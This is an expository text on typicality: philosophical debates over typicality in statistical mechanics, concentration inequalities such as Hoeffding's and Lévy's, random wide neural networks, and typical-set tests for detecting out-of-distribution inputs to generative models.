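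Frigg also questions whether equilibrium is always typical. The largest macrostate need not contain most of the microstates. In 200 coin tosses, exactly 100 heads is the most common result, but it makes up only 5.6% of the sequences, and in a million tosses an exactly even split makes up about 0.08%. A range around one half contains nearly all the sequences, so whether equilibrium is typical depends on how coarsely we define a macrostate. The standard proof that the largest macrostate is equilibrium also assumes that the molecules do not interact. This is a serious limitation if the system is the whole universe, where gravity pulls matter into clumps.

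### Would ergodicity help?

Frigg later tried to supply the missing condition on the laws. In an ergodic system, any part of the energy surface that is closed off from the rest either has measure zero or contains all but a set of measure zero. Over infinite time, almost every path therefore spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's share of the surface. If equilibrium takes up nearly all of the surface, almost every gas is in equilibrium nearly all the time. An epsilon-ergodic system is ergodic on all but a very small share of the surface.

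Frigg and Werndl (2012), in *Demystifying typicality*, claim that epsilon-ergodic laws are typical for gases, and conclude that a gas with typical initial conditions reaches equilibrium and stays there. Their argument uses "most" in two senses. They measure sets of microstates by volume, but compare laws of motion by a topology, which specifies when two laws are close. Laws that are typical in a topological sense could still be rare by some measure, as the Liouville numbers are.

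Lazarovici and Reichert, who also defend Boltzmann's account, reply that epsilon-ergodicity does not help. One serious difficulty is the time a path needs to cover the whole energy surface. Goldstein had already argued that ergodicity is irrelevant to ordinary gases, because this takes at least as long as the return time, about 10^(10²⁰). A gas spreads through a box far sooner than that.

Pitowsky illustrates the problem in *Typicality and the Role of the Lebesgue Measure in Statistical Mechanics* (2012) with a sinner in Hell who must watch a film of every possible picture of 1,000 by 1,000 black and white pixels. The film shows 25 pictures a second, each picture determines the next, and after the last one the film starts again. Nearly all the pictures look an even grey, so in the long run the film is grey. But it lasts more than 10^301,020 years, and these rules allow it to start with 50,000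 years of cinematic masterpieces. The film shows every picture equally often, which is the finite counterpart of ergodicity, but this does not let us predict what the sinner will see on a particular night.

Ergodicity does not seem to be necessary either. The Kac ring behaves like a gas approaching equilibrium although it is not ergodic, as Frigg himself notes. Frigg is right that the size of the equilibrium region is not enough, but the fix he proposes with Werndl concerns behavior over infinite time, and we need to explain what the gas in the box does in the next few minutes.

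### Reasons for preferring one measure

So far we have measured sets of microstates by their volume in phase space. Goldstein asks that a measure of typicality be natural, and that people could have agreed on it before considering the phenomenon they want to explain. He also asks that it be invariant, meaning that a set of microstates keeps the same size as they evolve. Otherwise, a property could stop being typical over time even though the same microstates lead to it. Volume in phase space is invariant under classical mechanics.

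Other measures may be invariant too. Frigg reports Zanghì's answer that volume is the only measure invariant under every law of the classical form. Frigg replies that the universe has only one set of laws, so it is unclear why invariance under other laws should matter.

Pitowsky tries to derive the right measure from counting. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n zeros and ones, and the size of a set of them is its share of that total. A condition on the first n digits should pick out the same share of infinite sequences as of finite ones, because adding more digits does not change the share. Half of all infinite sequences start with 1, for example. The rule that the sizes of separate sets add up, even for an infinite list of sets, then extends the measure to more complicated conditions. If we read each sequence as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, the measure is ordinary length. Pitowsky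 thinks this extension of counting is as natural as Cantor's extension of number to infinite sets.

Werndl objects that there are other ways to turn sequences into numbers. If Pitowsky assigns the number x to a sequence, we could assign that sequence sin²(πx/2) instead. Counting sequences in the same way then gives a measure on the interval with density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is greatest near the ends. The numbers from 0.99 to 1 make up 1% of the interval by length, but about 6.4% by this measure.

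This second measure is better for some systems. The logistic map, for example, repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). It sends every number from 0.45 to 0.55 into the range from 0.99 to 1, so by length, 10% of the starting points end up in 1% of the interval after one step. Length is therefore not invariant. The second measure is invariant, and it gives both ranges a size of about 6.4%. Werndl concludes that the choice of measure must depend on the laws of motion as well as the space of possible states.

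Werndl's own proposal starts with invariance, but this is not enough, because every measure is invariant if nothing ever moves. She therefore also ties the measure to the ways people might prepare a system. An experimenter who puts a gas in a box cannot control its microstate exactly, so the probability that the microstate lies in a given region of phase space should change only slightly if we shift the region slightly. Werndl allows any collection of such probability distributions, provided that each open region has positive probability under at least one of them. A set must then have measure zero exactly when it has probability zero under all these distributions.

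Werndl proves from these conditions that the standard measure of statistical mechanics is a typicality measure, and that every other typicality measure agrees with it about which sets have measure one. She also gives a version for sets of exceptions whose measure is very small rather than zero, in which any two typicality measures are interchangeable for practical purposes. She admits that our knowledge of how systems come to be in their initial states is limited. Her conditions are most convincing for gases in laboratories, and are harder to apply to the universe as a whole, which no experimenter prepared.

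### When does the choice matter?

The exact measure often makes no difference. A second measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the first if every set of size zero under the first also has size zero under the second. Hubert's *Reviving Frequentism* and *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) hold that the same properties are then typical under both measures.

This is too strong if the exceptions have a small but nonzero size. Suppose a set takes up a millionth of the interval from 0 to 1 by length. We can spread 99% of the weight evenly over that set and the remaining 1% evenly over everything else. The new measure still assigns zero to every set of length zero, but the points outside the small set, which used to be typical, are now atypical. Frigg raises this possibility for gases.

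For a gas, though, the new measure would have to be extremely uneven. The previous section showed that if no weight increases by more than a factor of M, the total weight of the exceptions also increases by at most a factor of M. Even if M were 10^(10¹⁹), exceptions with a relative volume of 10^(−10²⁰) could grow only to 10^(−9 × 10¹⁹). By contrast, if the exceptions make up one case in ten thousand, as for the photograph program, a factor of 10,000 could be enough to give them all the weight.

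### Typicality and probability

Goldstein thinks typicality is less detailed than probability. A measure of typicality only has to identify sets of exceptions that are small enough to ignore, so it doesn't matter whether some other set has size 1/2 or 3/4. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* likewise holds that a size of 1/3 has no significance in a measure whose only purpose is to define "most".

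Wilhelm separates size from likelihood, much as Badino does with the box of balls. He adds that typicality and probability support different explanations, and that typicality guides belief (through the Typical Principle) while probability guides degrees of confidence. His *Typicality First* applies the distinction to the law of large numbers. For a fair coin, the usual reading is that the share of heads will *probably* be close to the probability of heads. Wilhelm prefers to say that the share is close to that probability in the vast majority of possible sequences.

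Hubert goes further and uses typicality to define probability. The initial microstate, meaning the positions and velocities of all the particles involved, determines how each coin toss lands. If nearly all initial microstates lead to long series of tosses in which about half are heads, then the probability of heads is one half. The definition would be circular if "nearly all" meant "with high probability", so Hubert needs the measure to represent only the size of a set of microstates. He accepts that some ordinary uses of probability do not fit this definition and need a different account.

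Pitowsky agrees that counting is not probability, but thinks that Goldstein's notion is too weak. If we pair a typical infinite sequence of coin tosses with an exact copy of itself, each sequence is typical, but the two show heads together in half of the places, whereas two independent coins would do so in a quarter. To say that the *pair* is atypical, we need a measure on pairs, and Pitowsky would construct it from the full measure, which gives "half the cases" a definite meaning.

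Calling a property typical can mean something different from calling it highly probable, even though the mathematics is the same. Once we scale a measure so that its total is 1, it obeys every axiom of probability, so the same theorems hold under either name. But a viewer who has worked out the rule behind Pitowsky's film can be nearly certain whether the picture two minutes from now will be mostly black, while a viewer who knows nothing about the order of the pictures might put the probability that it will be at slightly less than one half. The share of pictures that are mostly black is the same for both viewers, so it cannot be a fact about how confident either of them should be.

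The sceptic has a better case about how typicality is used. The second viewer gets a probability from the count only by treating every picture as equally likely. Werndl's conditions also justify a measure by its relation to the probabilities with which people prepare systems, although she does not regard the measure itself as a probability. But when exceptions are as rare as they are for gases, typicality lets us draw a conclusion without knowing which probability distribution is correct, because a vast range of distributions would lead to the same conclusion. When the exception rate is one in ten thousand, the conclusion depends much more on the distribution, and there is less to gain from avoiding the word "probability".

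### What a typicality explanation needs

On Goldstein's account, we have explained a phenomenon once we have shown that it is typical of the possible initial conditions. Frigg doubts that this can explain the behaviour of any particular gas. If the gas started in a microstate that leads to equilibrium, that microstate and the laws explain what happened, however common such microstates are. The rarity of exceptional microstates also doesn't prevent a gas from starting in one. Typicality could still explain an event if explaining it only meant showing that it was reasonable to expect, but Frigg points out that defenders of typicality, including Goldstein, are generally hostile to making physics depend on what people know or expect.

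Frigg's argument works better for a single gas than for gases in general. The exact microstate of one gas would explain why that gas spread out, but it would not explain why many gases with different microstates all spread out. For that we need to know that the result hardly depends on the microstate, which is what a typicality claim provides.

Such an explanation can fail if we choose the measure after seeing what happened, because we could then put nearly all the weight on the few microstates from which a gas contracts, and so "explain" a contraction. Goldstein therefore requires a measure that people could have agreed on in advance. The collection also has to match what we know about how the system started, because a property that is typical of the whole energy surface may fail for every gas that has just left the corner of a box. The exceptions should be rare enough to stay rare under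 any other measure we have reason to take seriously.

Finally, the explanation has to show that the laws lead from nearly all the initial states to the phenomenon in the time it actually takes. Showing that nearly every path reaches equilibrium within 10^(10²⁰) years does not explain why a gas spreads through a box in minutes.

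## Why quantities with many independent parts are typically near their average

Two hundred tosses of a fair coin typically give between 50 and 150 heads, because a more lopsided count would require more than 150 separate tosses to land on the same side. In general, a quantity that depends a little on each of many independent parts nearly always lies close to its mean or median, a tendency mathematicians call concentration. Most provable typicality claims about large systems, including many about neural networks, are true for this reason.

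### The law of large numbers

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Take n independent quantities, each with mean μ and variance σ². The squared distance of their sum from nμ equals the n individual squared distances from μ added together, plus cross terms that each multiply one quantity's deviation by another's. Because the quantities are independent, every cross term averages to zero, so the variance of the sum is nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average of the n quantities has variance σ²/n.

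Markov's inequality, applied to the squared distance between this average A and μ, then gives Chebyshev's inequality:

P(|A − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (nt²).

For any fixed t, the right-hand side approaches zero as n grows. This is the weak law of large numbers, whether we read P as a likelihood or, as Wilhelm prefers, as the share of possible sequences.

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a fair coin has σ² = 1/4. The chance that the share of heads differs from one half by 0.05 or more is then at most 10% in 1,000 tosses and 1% in 10,000.

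The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a quantity typically falls from its average. For the average of n independent parts, each with standard deviation σ, it is σ/√n, which shrinks slowly as n grows. A tutorial from the statistical software project Stan points out that each extra decimal place of accuracy in a random-sampling estimate takes a hundred times as many samples. The tutorial also simulates a million runs of 100 trials, where each trial has an 80% chance of success. The number of successes ranged from 59 to 96, and in about 99% of the runs it was between 69 and 90.

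The law applies to the share of heads, not the count. The standard deviation of the count grows from about 16 in a thousand tosses to 500 in a million, but as a share of the tosses it falls from about 1.6% to 0.05%.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Chebyshev's inequality is usually far too cautious. Hoeffding found a much stronger bound for independent quantities X₁, …, Xₙ that each stay within a fixed range, from aᵢ to bᵢ. If S is their sum and E S is the mean of S, the bound, as *Some Basic Concentration Inequalities* (2024) states it, is

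P(|S − E S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

For coin tosses, the chance that the share of heads differs from one half by t or more is therefore at most 2 exp(−2nt²). With t = 0.05, this bound is 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%, for 1,000 tosses, and 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²², for 10,000. This tenfold increase in tosses reduces Chebyshev's bound by a factor of ten and Hoeffding's by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. Hoeffding's bound is still loose, since the exact chance for 1,000 tosses is about 0.17%.

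The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(s(S − E S)), for some positive number s, instead of to the squared distance. This exponential is a product of independent factors, one for each term of the sum, so its mean is the product of their means. By Hoeffding's lemma, the mean of the i-th factor is at most exp(s²(bᵢ − aᵢ)²/8). If C = Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)², then the chance that S exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−st + s²C/8). Choosing s = 4t/C minimizes this bound and gives exp(−2t²/C). The same argument gives the same bound for values below the mean, and adding the two bounds produces the factor of 2.

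Hoeffding's bound depends on the ranges but not the variance, which makes it weak for rare events. Suppose the photograph program has an error rate of 10⁻⁴, and we want a 95% chance that the error rate in a random sample is within 10⁻⁴ of the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this only if the sample has at least 184 million photographs. A sample of about 200,000 is enough by Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance, because an error that occurs once in ten thousand photographs has a variance of only about 10⁻⁴.

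### Functions that no single part can change much

Concentration isn't limited to sums. McDiarmid's inequality covers any function f of independent quantities X₁, …, Xₙ for which changing Xᵢ alone can change f by at most cᵢ:

P(|f − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²).

Suppose 1,000 guests each independently pick one of 1,000 hotel rooms at random. On average, about 368 rooms stay empty. Whether one room is empty affects the chance that another is, but the guests' choices are independent, and a guest who switches rooms changes the number of empty rooms by at most one. The chance that this number is 50 or more away from its mean is therefore at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%, the same bound as for the coins.

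Yufei Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* proves the inequality by revealing the independent quantities one at a time. In the hotel example, we would recalculate the expected number of empty rooms after learning each guest's choice. This forecast starts at 368 and ends at the true number. Each choice changes the forecast by an amount that averages zero and has a range of at most cᵢ. Hoeffding's exponential argument then applies to each change in turn, even though the changes may depend on one another.

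We can also use the inequality without knowing the mean. Suppose a host wants to seat n guests so that nobody shares a table with an acquaintance, and each pair of guests is acquainted with some fixed probability, independently of the other pairs. If one guest's acquaintances change, the host needs at most one more table. Shamir and Spencer used this in 1987 to show that the smallest number of tables needed stays close to its mean. For a million guests, it lies within about 2,000 of the mean with probability above 99.9%. Zhao notes that we can't learn from the proof what the mean is.

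### Why nearly all of a sphere lies near its equator

The coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 are not independent, because their squares must add up to 1. Lévy found a concentration inequality that applies there anyway. Let n be the number of coordinates, so that an ordinary sphere has n = 3, and let μ measure shares of the surface area. Suppose that moving a distance d along the surface never changes f by more than d. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, prove that if M is the median of f and n is greater than 2, then

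μ(|f − M| > t) ≤ exp(−nt²/2).

Latitude, measured in radians, is a function of this kind, and its median is zero because the two hemispheres have equal area. On an ordinary sphere, about 90% of the surface is more than 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, from the equator. On a sphere with a thousand coordinates, at most 0.7% of the surface is that far away, and with ten thousand coordinates, the fraction is at most 2 × 10⁻²².

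To see why, we can cut the sphere into slices of constant latitude. The slice at latitude θ is a sphere of radius cos θ with one fewer dimension, so its size is proportional to cosⁿ⁻² θ. At a latitude of 0.1 radians, cos θ is about 0.995, so on a globe the circle there is only half a percent shorter than the equator. With a thousand coordinates, the slice at that latitude is about 0.995⁹⁹⁸, or 0.7%, as large as the one at the equator.

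A point's height above the equator is one of its n coordinates. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/n, and a typical coordinate has a size of around 1/√n, or 0.01 when n is ten thousand. According to Tumulka (2024), in *Typicality Reasoning in Quantum Statistical Mechanics*, the coordinates of most points on a high-dimensional sphere have a nearly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with this width. Any direction can be the pole, so nearly all the surface lies near any given equator. But no point lies near every equator, because each point is the pole of one.

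For other functions, the argument uses the fact that, of all regions with a given area, a round cap has the smallest boundary. A cap also gains the least area when we add every point within a distance t of the region. The region where f is at most M covers at least half the sphere, so enlarging it by t covers at least as much as enlarging a hemisphere by t. The enlarged hemisphere leaves out at most ½ exp(−nt²/2) of the surface. Since f is at most M + t throughout the enlarged region, it exceeds M + t on at most that fraction of the sphere. The same reasoning limits how often f falls below M − t.

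Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, describes concentration for independent quantities in a similar way. If a set of outcomes has measure at least one half, then most outcomes are close to it, and he makes "most" exact by bounding the measure of the exceptions. (This is less welcome if the set consists of inputs that a model gets wrong.)

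### Wide networks with random weights

Before training a neural network, engineers usually set its weights to independent random numbers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron has many inputs of similar size, no single product affects the sum much, and the sum has a nearly Gaussian distribution over random draws of the weights. One neuron's output can still vary a lot from draw to draw, but statistics of a whole layer hardly change.

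Suppose the sums of a layer's neurons, for some fixed input, are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The length of the layer's output is the square root of the sum of the neurons' squared outputs. Changing the sums by a total distance d changes this length by at most d. A Gaussian version of Lévy's inequality, which Aubrun and colleagues also prove, then implies that the length differs from its mean by 4 or more with probability at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%, however many neurons there are. With 10,000 neurons the mean length is about 71, so the length is typically within 6% of its mean. With a million neurons the mean is about 707, and the length is typically within 0.6% of it.

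Several theorems about networks at initialisation depend on this. In the 1990s Neal showed that a network with one very wide hidden layer approximates a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any fixed list of inputs have a nearly Gaussian joint distribution over random draws of the weights. Later theorems extend this result to deep networks. The statistics of each wide layer are typically close to their averages, so the next layer receives inputs with nearly the same statistics from draw to draw.

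Another example is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. To calculate it for two inputs, we find how sensitive the network's output on each input is to each weight, multiply the two sensitivities, and add up the products over all the weights. The total measures how much a small training step on one input will change the output on the other. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, this total changes little from one random draw of the weights to another.

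The weights stop being independent during training, because each update depends on the network's errors, which depend on all the weights. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 10,000 independent terms, each with mean zero and size about 1, divided by 100. The output is then typically of size about 1. If training moves every term by 0.01 in the same direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 / 100, which is 1. If the terms moved by 0.01 in independent random directions, the output would typically change by only 0.01. So coordinated changes can greatly change a wide network's output even when each term hardly changes.

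When such small movements are enough, the layers' statistics stay close to their initial values, and theorems about random weights still help describe the trained network. Zhilin Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that kernel theories describe training in which a network's features, the aspects of an input that its neurons respond to, change slowly. Zhao warns that such a theorem may explain why training converges in a wide network without explaining how the network learns new features. This is a serious limitation because learning useful features is a large part of what people want from training.

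Ordinary training cannot reach the measure-zero exceptions to Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem about prompts, but it can reach the exceptions that concentration leaves, which have small but positive measure. Training is meant to reach them, because hardly any network with random weights can identify the subject of a photograph.

### When concentration fails

Independence can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose a mint's stamping machine has a fault on half of all days that makes coins land heads 60% of the time, and the opposite fault on the other days, which makes them land heads 40% of the time. A coin from an unknown day has a 50% chance of landing heads. Two coins from the same day agree 52% of the time, and few people would notice the difference from the 50% expected of independent coins.

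Now toss 10,000 coins from a single day. The share of heads will be close to either 60% or 40%. By Hoeffding's inequality, applied to that day's coins, the chance that it comes within 0.05 of one half is at most 2 × 10⁻²². If the coins had been independent and fair, the chance of *missing* one half by that much would have been at most 4 × 10⁻²². In general, if every pair of quantities has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

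σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below ρσ², however large n becomes. For these coins ρ is only 0.04, but the standard deviation of the share of heads cannot fall below 0.1. A program's errors on photographs from one faulty camera could be related in the same way.

Dependence doesn't always prevent concentration. Hoeffding's bound also holds for balls drawn from a box without replacement, even though each black ball drawn makes the next one less likely to be black. *Classifying the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions* (2024) examines which other kinds of dependence preserve concentration for strings of zeros and ones.

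Heavy tails cause a different problem, because a single part can be large enough to dominate the average. Suppose a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall sends out flashes at random angles towards the wall. Each flash has a 50% chance of landing within a metre of the point nearest the lamp, and the average position of a million flashes has the same chance of being that close. Averaging doesn't help because a few flashes leave almost parallel to the wall and land very far away. The positions have a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean for the average to approach.

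Even when the mean and variance are finite, a sample may have to be impractically large before its average is likely to be near the mean. An insurer that covered only a hundred of the million-dollar houses described earlier would pay nothing for fires in about 99% of years.

Concentration also guarantees little about a case that somebody picks after looking at the results. Suppose a laboratory gives 1,000 yes-or-no questions to 10,000 networks that all guess at random. Each has a chance of about 0.09% of getting at least 55% right, so about nine should do so. Reporting only the best score would make a guessing network look skilled. A longer test can solve this problem. With 10,000 questions, the chance that any of the networks scores at least five points away from 50% is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, by the union bound.

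There can also be too many possible choices for this remedy to work. Take a neuron with 10,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. For any input pattern fixed in advance, the neuron's weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who can see the weights could match the sign of each input to the sign of its weight, which makes every product positive and gives a sum of about 80. A sum that large has a probability below 10^(−1,300) for a pattern fixed in advance, but there are 2^(10,000), or about 10^(3,010), patterns to choose from.

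## Typical sets and the detection of unusual inputs

The log-probability of a long sequence of independent symbols is a sum with one term per symbol, so by the law of large numbers, the log-probability per symbol is typically close to its mean. Claude Shannon used this in 1948 to work out how far we can compress a message. Machine learning researchers now use it to look for inputs that differ from a model's training data.

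### Entropy and equipartition

Suppose a source produces symbols independently, and produces each symbol x with probability p(x). The information content of x is −log₂ p(x) bits, so rare symbols have more of it than common ones. The entropy of the source is the average information content of a symbol:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads has an information content of 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.469 bits.

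The typical set contains every sequence of n symbols whose information content per symbol is within some tolerance t of the entropy:

|−(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H| ≤ t.

The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that, for any t > 0, the probability of the typical set tends to 1 as n grows. It follows from the weak law of large numbers. The probability of a sequence of independent symbols is the product of their probabilities, so its information content per symbol is the average of n independent quantities −log₂ p(xᵢ), each with mean H. For large n, this average lies within t of H with high probability.

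There are at most 2^(n(H + t)) typical sequences, because each has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H + t)) and their probabilities add up to at most 1. "Equipartition" means that these sequences share the total probability roughly equally. The approximation is in the exponent, so two typical sequences can differ in probability by a large factor.

### The most probable sequence

If we toss the 90% coin 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Any particular sequence with exactly 900 heads has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹, but there are about 10¹⁴⁰ such sequences, and their total probability is about 4.2%. All heads is therefore the best guess for the exact sequence, even though we should expect around 100 tails.

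With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the typical set contains the sequences with 869 to 931 heads, which have a total probability of about 99.9%. The all-heads sequence is too probable to be typical, because it has 0.152 bits per toss, which is 0.317 bits below the entropy.

The typical set contains at most 2⁵⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or fewer than one in 10¹²⁹. We could therefore give every typical sequence its own 569-bit label instead of recording all 1,000 tosses, and we would need a longer description only about one time in a thousand.

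### The Gaussian shell

For continuous distributions, a probability density replaces p(x), and an integral replaces the sum in the entropy. If a point has 10,000 independent coordinates, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2). The density is therefore highest at the centre, where it is about 10^(2,171) times as high as at a distance of 100.

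Samples from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions almost never fall near the centre, even though the density is highest there, because the region around the centre has so little volume. The surface area of a sphere of radius r grows as r^(9,999). The chance of landing at distance r is proportional to this area times the density, which is greatest when r is √9,999, or almost exactly 100. Since r² is a sum of 10,000 independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, r typically differs from 100 by only about 0.7. More than 99.99% of samples lie between 97 and 103 from the centre.

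For a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, let r be a point's distance from the centre. With natural logarithms, the point's information content equals the entropy plus (r² − 10,000)/2. The typical set is therefore a thin shell around radius 100, and the centre, where the density peaks, lies far outside it.

### A test for foreign images

A generative model learns a probability distribution over inputs such as images. The density it assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood. In 1994 Bishop proposed treating low-likelihood inputs as foreign, meaning they come from a different source than the training data.

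This method can fail badly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a model called Glow that was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like frogs, ships and trucks. Glow gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, than to the CIFAR-10 images. Yet images generated from the model never looked like house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that the SVHN images, like the centre of the Gaussian, have high density but lie outside the typical set.

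They therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M images x₁, …, x_M, they calculate

D = |(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ|,

where Ĥ is an estimate of the model's entropy, namely the average of −log p over the training images. To choose a cut-off for D, they draw many random batches of M images from familiar images that the model did not train on. The cut-off is the value that D stays below in 99% of these batches, and the test flags any new batch that exceeds it.

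They tried the test on Glow and two other kinds of generative model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs images from shorter codes. They trained some of the models on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, and used the test to detect letters (NotMNIST) or handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the share of batches from other datasets that the test flagged.

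| Model and training images | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In these experiments the test flagged at most 5% of familiar batches. Averages over larger batches vary less, which makes a small difference between two sources easier to detect. A t-test comparing average log-likelihoods did about as well on the natural photographs. This suggests that most of the improvement came from averaging over a batch and from flagging high likelihoods as well as low ones, neither of which requires the theory of typical sets.

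PixelCNN failed on NotMNIST because it gave the letters almost the same range of likelihoods as the clothes. Nalisnick and colleagues report a worse case with Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. CIFAR-10 photographs had an average log-likelihood even closer to the training average than new faces did, so any cut-off on distance from that average low enough to flag the photographs would also flag the faces. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from the similar CIFAR-100, even when each batch contained 150 images. They conclude that relying on likelihoods has a fundamental limitation.

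### Single inputs

A program usually has to judge photographs one at a time and may never receive a batch of foreign ones. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested single images and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random foreign image gets a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

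With models similar to PixelCNN and CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, flagging only images with low likelihoods detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.16, where 0.5 is chance level. Flagging images whose likelihoods were far from the median for familiar images, in either direction, raised the AUROC to 0.69. But this two-sided test lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77 when the unfamiliar images were CelebA faces. With TinyImageNet as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the two-sided test reached only 0.55.

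Passing the test also reveals little about an input's structure. We can adapt an example from Wang and colleagues to the Gaussian above. Suppose we choose two random numbers whose squares add up to 2, and repeat the pair 5,000 times to get 10,000 coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 10,000, so the point is exactly 100 from the centre and passes as typical, even though the repetition makes it obvious that the coordinates were not drawn independently. Wang and colleagues' own test checks for correlations of this kind, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN and 0.97 on CelebA, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

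### Is there always a typical set?

We can define a typical set for any distribution with finite entropy, but the set need not contain nearly all the probability. Wang and colleagues point out that the concentration results they know of cover only special classes of distributions, while many applications involve more general ones.

Suppose half of a collection consists of simple drawings and half of detailed photographs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible drawings and 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible photographs, all equally likely within their own half. Each drawing has an information content of 1,001 bits and each photograph 3,001, so the entropy is 2,001 bits, which is 1,000 bits away from the information content of every image in the collection. A test that accepts only images with an information content near the entropy would therefore reject the whole collection and accept a foreign image with an information content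 of 2,001 bits. Testing the average over a large batch of independent images would fix the first problem, because that average does approach 2,001 bits for images from the collection, but a batch of those foreign images would also pass.

For continuous data, the typical set can also depend on how we represent the data. If we replace each coordinate of the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian with its percentile, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, we lose no information, but the density becomes 1 everywhere in the new space. Every point then has exactly the average log-density and is typical, including the one that corresponds to the Gaussian's centre.

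Glow converts each image reversibly into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, whose distribution should be roughly Gaussian. One can therefore test an image by checking whether its latent vector lies near the Gaussian shell, instead of checking the image's density. Nalisnick and colleagues tried both methods with Glow trained on FashionMNIST. For batches of ten images, the shell method flagged every batch of NotMNIST letters but no batch of MNIST digits. The density method flagged 69% of the letter batches and all the digit batches.

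In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) suggest why images unlike the training data can still lie on the shell. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have 3,072 coordinates each, so the shell should have a radius of √3,072, or about 55.4. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 images lay near that radius, but so did SVHN images, which are photos of house numbers. Osada and colleagues suggest that the SVHN images' unfamiliar content moves them away from the centre, while their simplicity moves them towards it, and that the two effects cancel.

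To test the effect of simplicity, they smoothed some CIFAR-10 images and added noise to others. In all five types of model they tried, smoother images moved towards the centre and noisier ones moved away. This supports the claim that simplicity moves images towards the centre, but it doesn't show where images of house numbers would have been without that effect. A detector that used an image's complexity as a separate variable, alongside its likelihood in the latent space, identified all the foreign datasets in their evaluation.

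### Where the idea stands now

Researchers still disagree about what causes the misleading likelihoods. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some attribute them to the difference between high density and high probability, and others to errors in the models' estimates of density. Wang and colleagues found that even a simple Gaussian model of CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihoods to nearly all SVHN images, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. But this Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs, so the result does not rule out estimation error.

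*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the problem persists and is especially pronounced when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones. The typicality test is still used. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies it to single images and reports significant gains, with SVHN and two kinds of artificial image as the foreign sets. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares it with other methods on recordings of brain activity.

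A more basic criticism is that density and typicality both depend on details that may not matter to us. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a generative model that captures how common each breed is. Likelihood could then make any dog seem a hundred times more foreign than any cat. The paper argues that detection requires coarser descriptions of the inputs that ignore such differences.

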